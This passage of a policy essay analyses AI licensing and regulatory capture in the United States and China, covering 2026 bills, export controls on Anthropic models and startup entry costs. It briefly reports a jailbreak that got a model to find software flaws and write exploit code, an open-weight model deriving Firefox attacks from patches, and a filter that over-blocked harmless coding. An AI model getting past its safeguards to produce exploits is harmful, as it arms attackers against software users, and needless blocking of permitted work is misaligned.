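Wheeler quoted a leaked Google email whose author warned, "We have no moat". The author thought one person with a good laptop could now do experiments that had recently required a major research organisation. If so, the leading companies had a commercial reason to want protection. But a licence that applied only above a certain scale would not have stopped people with laptops. It would have done more to hold back well-funded companies trying to build a better model than GPT-4.

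Wheeler agreed with Altman about the need for safety standards and a new agency, but he wanted the standards to apply to everyone who offers AI, with or without a licence. He gave the example of a talking toy, Tickle Me Elmo, which emits a weak radio signal. The FCC limits the interference such a toy may cause and leaves its design to the manufacturer. This approach works well when a regulator can measure the harm, as the FCC can with radio interference, but it is harder to apply to a model that might help someone make a weapon.

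### Why did OpenAI turn against prior approval?

In May 2025 Altman testified in the Senate again, and this time he opposed making companies get government approval before they release a model. OpenAI was still a leading developer, so Stigler's theory would have predicted no change in his position.

One possible explanation is that in 2023 Altman had in mind a different kind of licence, one that covered a company's whole effort and that a developer could win once and keep. Under release approval, OpenAI would have had to apply again every few months, whenever it had a new model, and each delay would have given its competitors time to catch up.

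The competition had also changed by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. An American licence would have raised OpenAI's costs without slowing DeepSeek's research in China, so it offered OpenAI less of the advantage that Salop and Scheffman described.

The political threat had also receded. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the period when OpenAI openly advocated licensing and governments gathered for a summit on AI safety with a later one, when the federal government opposed even state attempts to regulate frontier AI. McChesney's account of politics would suggest that OpenAI had supported licensing partly to avoid something worse. If so, it had much less to avoid by 2025.

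Any of these explanations could be true even if Altman was sincere on both occasions. Together they show that an incumbent's support for licensing can be temporary, because it depends on what the licence covers, who the rivals are and what the government might do instead.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through clause by clause. Under the blueprint, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, for testing before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

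OpenAI asked for a compulsory test, but not for a licence. It also wanted yearly audits by outside firms, reports of serious incidents, and a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks.

Khan compares the CAISI test to a disclosure duty combined with a well-funded government "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. She points out that disclosure can't prevent a release that the evaluators warned against, and that damages paid after a catastrophe don't undo it. The deadline makes the test weakest when CAISI has the most work. American drug law had a similar weakness until Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. Khan suggests giving an overworked CAISI a limited extension instead.

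OpenAI said its plan should not lock in the industry's current structure. Khan replied that audits and tests would still act as a "tollbooth" for a startup trying to reach the frontier. The burden on startups would depend on which models the law covers and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI settled neither question.

Leading developers might gain more from influencing the licensing test than from the cost it imposes on competitors. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with leading developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up the development of better AI. There is no agreed measure yet, and much of the expertise is inside the companies. Khan warns that whoever defines the measure also defines what counts as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' help, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders check them, and keep the final say.

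Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published its own framework, which proposed tests modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, which makes this proposal much closer to a release approval.

The two companies had similar market positions, but they disagreed about whether the government should be able to refuse permission. Anthropic may have been more worried about the danger. It may also have expected to do well under such a system, since Carpenter's work on drug approval suggests that a regulator can decide faster about a company it already knows. But the same reasoning would apply to OpenAI, so market position can't explain the difference by itself.

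The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. This condition resembles that of a licence, but it would be imposed by an agreement among companies.

### The bills in Congress

| Proposal in 2026 | Who made it | When officials could stop a model |
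|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | A leading developer | Never, though they would test it before release |
| Anthropic's framework, June | A leading developer | Before or after release, if it failed a test |
| FRONTIER Act, July | House members from both parties | At any stage, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate negotiations, September | Leading senators from both parties | Before release, if they judged it unsafe |
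| Ban Superintelligence Act, September | Senator Bernie Sanders and House Democrats | Before a developer without a permit started work on it |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | House members from both parties | When it posed a serious and immediate danger |

The clearest request for a licence came from some of the industry's strongest critics. A bill unveiled by Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Developers would need a permit from the department to work on "advanced" AI short of superintelligence (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The department's secretary would decide what counts as advanced, could change the definition as the technology improved, and would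 have complete access to developers' data centres and computer systems. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would reportedly require approval before release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation and wanted the law to require independent monitors inside every company. He also warned against rules that "lock in monopolies" or shut out competitors for decades.

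The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, requires no licence from developers. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a company's size:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
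| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register, publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator to assess its safety continuously |

A startup that had spent $3 billion but earned only $40 million would have only the duties in the first row. The bill puts the heaviest costs on the largest companies, which in this respect is the opposite of what an incumbent seeking protection would want. An earlier draft, published in June, defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under that definition, a company with $100 million in revenue would not have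 counted as large, however much it spent on AI. The July version counts it as large once it has spent $1 billion.

Only outside evaluators would need a licence under the FRONTIER Act. They would judge whether a very large developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

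A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The bill would bar the rest of the federal government from restricting a model on the same grounds.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a similar combination of duties and emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors want safety plans, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties. They would let states pass stronger laws, whereas the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties of the kinds it covers.

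In September, Senate negotiators were considering giving the government the power to block unsafe AI models before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a refusal in federal court. The talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who had not yet settled how much power the government would hold. A general power to refuse releases would be close to licensing, even if the bill did not use the word "licence".

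### Who supports the bills?

Some of the groups most worried about AI have asked for strict standards but not for licensing. In September a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to Senate leaders to call for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment (ARI, 2026). The coalition also wanted states to keep the power to pass further rules.

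That last demand has divided supporters of regulation more than licensing has. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its override of state laws. ARI paid for advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state legislation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed the override.

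The July version won some support outside the industry. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called it "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Fathom, which promotes independent evaluation of AI, also welcomed it, and Capitol Releases quotes Fathom's chief executive in favour of a competitive market of evaluators. That market's competitiveness would depend partly on how many evaluators the government licensed. The first to receive licences would become incumbents, with the usual incumbent's reasons to prefer a difficult test for later applicants.

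Opponents of licensing, such as the American Enterprise Institute, have focused on its cost to startups. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to answer that concern with the spending thresholds. According to a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, the thresholds would let smaller innovators build products instead of dealing with "unnecessary federal red tape".

### Is there evidence of capture?

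The 2023 requests for licensing can't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because they did not produce an American licensing law. They are evidence only of what Altman and Microsoft said they wanted.

The best-documented lobbying from that period was for weaker rules. In 2022, OpenAI urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as "high-risk" under the EU's proposed AI Act, a label that would have brought strict duties. TIME reported this in June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, using documents it had obtained from the European Commission. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that month did not automatically apply the label to such systems.

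These documents show that OpenAI wanted lighter duties and lobbied for them, and the law moved in that direction. But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties, so it is unclear how much influence OpenAI had. The Parliament also gave developers of general-purpose models a separate, shorter list of duties. To call the result regulatory capture, one would have to show that this list served the public worse than the high-risk rules would have.

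In the United States, OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act both include yearly audits, incident reports and an override of state laws, and neither requires approval before release. The blueprint is unlikely to have been the Act's source. Although Altman met congressional leaders in the week that OpenAI published it, Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft that same week. OpenAI said it had taken its main requirements from state legislation in California, New York and Illinois, and the House members could have done the same. They also included emergency stop orders, whereas OpenAI wanted CAISI to have no power to block a release.

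The override of state laws looks most like a favour to the industry. It would save national companies the cost of following several sets of rules, but it would not make any model safer. Small developers would save money too, and a single national standard could be an improvement if it were strict enough and ready in time. Khan doubts that OpenAI's version would be ready in time. Congress could cancel California's law, which is already in force, as soon as it passed a federal one, but CAISI might need years to develop the tests meant to replace it.

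## What has happened where governments already approve AI releases?

Congress has not passed a licensing law for AI, but in June 2026 federal officials kept new Anthropic and OpenAI models from the general public. They used export controls against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI. China has required developers to clear public chatbots with the government since 2023.

### How officials came to choose the customers

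On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company itself decided not to put the model on general sale, and gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The partners named at the launch included Apple, JPMorganChase and Nvidia, as well as Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the initial group of about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

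The government soon had a say in who could join them. When Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies in late April, the White House told it not to, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with partners and officials, Anthropic added about 150.

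President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. All of this is voluntary. The agencies had 60 days to work out the details.

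The order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement limits only what section 3 can authorise. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security partners, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

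The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The researchers had used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

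Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests are right, attackers could get the same help from another model despite the order. Officials still had some reason for caution, because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, and on 12 June nobody could be sure that a more serious jailbreak would not follow.

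Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

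On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This first group comprised more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The company promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for the government's own research.

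### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but two White House offices asked it to begin with a small group of partners acceptable to the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, sent officials the names of possible customers and received the officials' comments, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

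In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The company said it had accepted the arrangement as the surest way to a wider release within weeks.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the government had given it a green light.

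| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required an export licence, 12 June | Required an export licence, 12 June | Asked for a limited launch, late June |
| First users under the restriction | None | More than 100 American organisations, 26 June | A small group of partners, 26 June |
| General release | 9 June, and again from 1 July | None, by Anthropic's choice | 9 July |

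### An unpublished framework and a public accord

The executive order had called for a permanent version of these arrangements by the start of August. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished it on time but refused to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. A company that takes part presumably learns some of the rules, but neither voters nor a startup deciding whether to build a frontier model can look them up.

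On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the next agreement, a public accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

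The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some. By 31 December each must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

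The accord is much less like a licence than the events of June were, because a company that misses a deadline may embarrass itself but can still release its models.

### Was this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the government's actions in 2026 together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, had come to a similar view when the president signed the order. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, written while Fable was off the market, he told developers that "in practice, you do need an explicit green light from the government now". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the White House had announced a voluntary process and then turned to export controls.

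After reports that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official denied it, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. The official cited the disclaimer in the executive order.

This described the law correctly for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI would have broken no rule by releasing it on 26 June. But it was wrong for Fable, because the letter of 12 June made it illegal to give foreigners access without a licence. The system as a whole resembled what Biber and Ruhl call a general permit, under which an activity is lawful until an agency withdraws its approval.

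A company would also have been unwise to rely on the law alone. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Ball says the export controls followed that refusal. When officials made their request to OpenAI two weeks later, OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic.

Even without threats, developers have reasons to take part. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, observes that the test is classified, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Taking part also gives the developer some influence over who gets early access. Reddy considers whether a developer could make the scheme irrelevant by declining to take part, but thinks this unlikely after June.

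Many of these critics do not object to the government having the power to stop a release. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, as some pending bills would. On the day it switched off Fable, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in statute. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also argues for formal review of the biggest models from the leading laboratories.

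Critics object mainly to the lack of rules. Ball contrasts this with drug approval. The FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons listed in a statute and must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal. The government never published its order to Anthropic.

Without such rules, nobody outside the government can tell whether it treated Anthropic fairly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no clear reason why the order applied only to Anthropic. In February the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and some people suspected retaliation. Ball adds that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, had praised OpenAI in the spring for making GPT-5.5 widely available and called the model about as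 capable as Mythos.

Retaliation seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since OpenAI had better relations with the administration and still had to delay its model. But officials sent OpenAI a request and sent Fable's developer an order without reasons. That difference could reflect a grudge, or it could be because Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. If the government had published its test, anyone could have asked whether Fable failed something that GPT-5.5 had passed.

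### Who gained and who lost?

Anthropic lost sales of its best general-purpose model for more than two weeks while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove notes that investors also had to consider the risk that officials would switch off its models again.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, gained less from Fable's absence than one might expect. It presumably won some customers, since GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. But if it had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, it would have had five days to sell a new flagship model before Fable came back. Instead, GPT-5.6 reached the public eight days after Fable's return. If the government meant to help OpenAI against Anthropic, the delay to GPT-5.6 worked against that aim.

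Amazon's part is also hard to explain simply as sabotage by a competitor. Amazon develops its own AI models, but it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and earned money by selling access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

The organisations with early access did best, because they could repair their systems with a tool their competitors lacked. On 26 June, more than 100 of them regained Mythos while ordinary customers still had neither model. There is a good safety argument for letting hospitals, banks and software makers find their weaknesses first. But the executive order includes no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as a legal commentary on Mondaq points out, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the scheme may in effect create tiers, with certain companies getting the most capable models early. Foreign partners waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating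 with the government over their access to Mythos when Fable returned.

The Center for American Progress imagines a worse case, in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under an unpublished framework the public might not find out if it did.

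Large developers may also gain influence over the rules. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. It would rate each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were accurate. A published scale would make it harder for officials to act arbitrarily, but it would apply to the products of the companies writing it.

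None of this shows whether informal approval is making the industry more concentrated. Both restrictions lasted less than three weeks and affected two of the strongest companies in the market. If a startup gave up because it couldn't afford engineers in Washington, the events of one summer wouldn't show it.

### China's filing system

China's system is older and covers far more companies. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion, it must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Although this is called filing, officials test the service and can withhold clearance, so in practice it is a licence.

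The regulator had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and has cleared many more since. The first group, cleared in August 2023, included large companies such as Baidu and ByteDance and startups such as Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax. Firms that build applications on an already cleared model can use a simpler local procedure. The system has not reserved the market for a few incumbents, though the regulator doesn't publish a list of the companies it turned away or those that never applied.

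The tests are mostly about content. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with threats to state power and "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. The developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The 5 per cent cap limits excessive caution. No equivalent limit applied when Anthropic's new filter began to interrupt its users' ordinary programming.

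Officials still have discretion despite the published numbers. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed at first for unclear reasons and passed months later, after guesswork and advice from other companies.

The Chinese rule also does not cover much of what worries people about frontier models. It applies to services for the public in mainland China and exempts models that a company develops or uses only internally. A laboratory could therefore build a model as capable as Mythos and use it in-house without filing anything under these measures.

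## Would a licence keep new firms out of frontier AI?

Building frontier AI is already so expensive that few companies try. A licence reduces competition only if it stops or weakens a firm that could otherwise have afforded to enter.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and that their systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts only four substantial companies that sell access to closed models, whose weights stay on the developer's own servers.

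Leading the field costs far more than building one system. In the three months to September 2026, Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion and revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing.

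On these figures, a licence that applied only to such companies would exclude almost nobody, because anyone who can raise tens of billions of dollars can also pay for safety tests and lawyers. *Certified Safe* treats the high cost of entry as an advantage for release approval, because officials would have only a few models to examine.

### Catching up costs less than leading

A firm can get close to the frontier for much less than Anthropic spends, which is a problem for this argument. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. A commenter replied that the largest models, such as Fable, may still have taken more.

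The computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million if chips cost $2 an hour. An Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, the training would take about 70 million chip-hours. The developer would also have to pay for researchers, data and failed experiments, but a well-funded startup could afford the computing.

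A firm that follows the leaders can sometimes build a similar model for far less money. In a comparison across four benchmarks, SemiAnalysis scored OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5 and DeepSeek's V3, released seven months later, at 94.1. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

Costs also keep falling. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of using AI at a given level of performance has dropped by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Training costs may fall at a different rate, but even if the price of computing fell by only 30 per cent a year, the $140 million training run would cost about $24 million in five years. A licence required above a fixed amount of computing would by then cover many firms that nobody had in mind when it became law.

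The firms at the frontier change as well. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, were all founded in 2023, the year Altman first asked the Senate for licensing. A list of frontier developers drawn up for that hearing would have left out all three. A licence might not have stopped them, since Musk could have afforded almost any compliance bill and the other two were in China, beyond the reach of an American agency. It would have been most likely to keep out an American startup with good researchers and a few hundred million dollars.

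### What would a licence cost a newcomer?

Suppose a licence costs any firm, regardless of size, $20 million a year for testing, security, audits and legal work. A large laboratory, resembling Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, spends $70 billion a year and has sales of $68 billion. A newcomer spends $500 million a year and has nothing to sell until officials approve its first model.

During an approval delay, the large laboratory keeps selling its previous model, so it loses only the extra sales the new one would have brought in, assumed here to be 10 per cent of revenue. The newcomer has no sales but must still pay its staff and computing bills.

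| | Large laboratory | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $70 billion | $500 million |
| Compliance cost of $20 million, as a share of yearly spending | 0.03% | 4% |
| Cost of a 30-day delay | $560 million (0.8%) | $41 million (8%) |
| Cost of a 90-day delay | $1.7 billion (2.4%) | $123 million (25%) |

Relative to spending, the compliance cost is about 140 times higher for the newcomer, but 4 per cent of its spending would probably not deter investors who hope to own part of the next Anthropic. If compliance cost $100 million, it would take up 20 per cent of the newcomer's spending, and some investors would surely invest elsewhere.

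The delay is more dangerous. Suppose the newcomer has raised $750 million, enough for 18 months, and needs 12 months to build its model. That leaves six months to find customers before the money runs out, and a 90-day wait would cut that to three. An established firm has no such deadline. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

These figures probably overstate the newcomer's loss, since its researchers can start on the next model while they wait. If half the spending during the delay is useful, the cost of a 90-day wait falls to 12 per cent of yearly spending. The table also counts only one delay. A large laboratory that released four models a year and waited 90 days for each would lose $6.7 billion, or nearly 10 per cent of its spending. That gives a market leader a good reason to dislike release approval even when it hurts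 newcomers more, and it fits OpenAI's change of position between 2023 and 2025.

### A 90-day wait and a 93-day lead

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of each leading open-weight model by finding the date when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public, which is a long time in this market. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

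Other measures give a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions, possibly because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Closed laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, which none of these measures would include.

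If every developer had to wait 90 days, a firm 93 days behind would stay 93 days behind. The gap would change only if some firms waited longer than others. Carpenter's work on drug approval suggests that officials might move faster for laboratories they know. If they took 30 days over a familiar laboratory and 90 over a newcomer, the gap would grow to 153 days. If costs kept falling at the rate Roodman estimates, the newcomer's customers could buy the same performance elsewhere for about half the price by the time it was allowed to sell.

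A licence that delayed releases only in the United States could protect Anthropic from American startups but expose it to a foreign competitor, Moonshot. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and scored about as well as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which went on sale on 23 October. With a 30-day wait, Fable 5.1 would still have arrived about three weeks before Kimi. A 90-day wait would have delayed it until 30 November, more than five weeks after Kimi.

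### Developers who can't take a model back

Anthropic could switch Fable off in June and put it back on sale with a new filter because every user reached the model through Anthropic's systems. Moonshot has no such control over weights it has published. It can't see what people do with them or stop someone from training the safeguards away.

A licence that required developers to monitor users, or to be able to recall a model, would cost a closed laboratory little but shut out open-weight developers completely, however much money they had. Amazon could easily afford a $20 million compliance bill, but it cannot recall Ergo any more than a startup could.

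Open-weight developers could meet other conditions, such as testing a model after deliberately trying to remove its safeguards, or letting outsiders probe it on the developer's servers before releasing the weights. Moonshot's release already included a short interval when the model was available but its weights were not. On the day the model went on sale, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the weights would follow by 4 November, twelve days later.

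The inability to recall a model is a safety problem as well as a competitive handicap. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its code before users receive the update, and GLM 5.3 worked out the flaws from those fixes. A closed laboratory can look for customers who are doing this and cut them off. The recall condition therefore serves safety, which makes it weak evidence of capture. It would look much more suspicious if it applied to open-weight models too weak to do serious harm.

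Users have a good deal to lose if these developers disappear. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text by which developers bill) and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Willison reports that Kimi scored 55 on one widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model and undercut Moonshot, and users can run it on their own machines and keep their data there.

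OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol is as cheap as Kimi, though. Competition of some sort is already affecting Anthropic, which told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without open-weight models, users would have to rely on a few closed laboratories to keep undercutting one another.

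Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, adds that competition can make chatbots safer. Someone who gets a biased or false answer from one chatbot can check it against another, or against a newspaper, and Zhang argues that licensing would weaken this check. The argument works for misinformation, where the user wants the truth, but not for attacks on Firefox, where competition only gives the attacker a wider choice of tools.

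### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on how expensive technology regulation affects small firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. The GDPR set large fines for violations and required legal work that a small company could not reduce in proportion to its size, though it did not require firms to obtain a licence.

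*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, whose technology they used. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so a standard index of concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase came from Google and Facebook.

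Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed about 110,000 websites for 18 months and likewise found that Google lost less business than smaller vendors and gained market share.

The effect on new products was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The researchers were more worried about the fall in new apps, because nobody can predict which ones will become popular. Their economic model implies that in the long run consumers lose about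 a third of the benefit they would have had from apps. That figure depends on the model and leaves out the value of better privacy.

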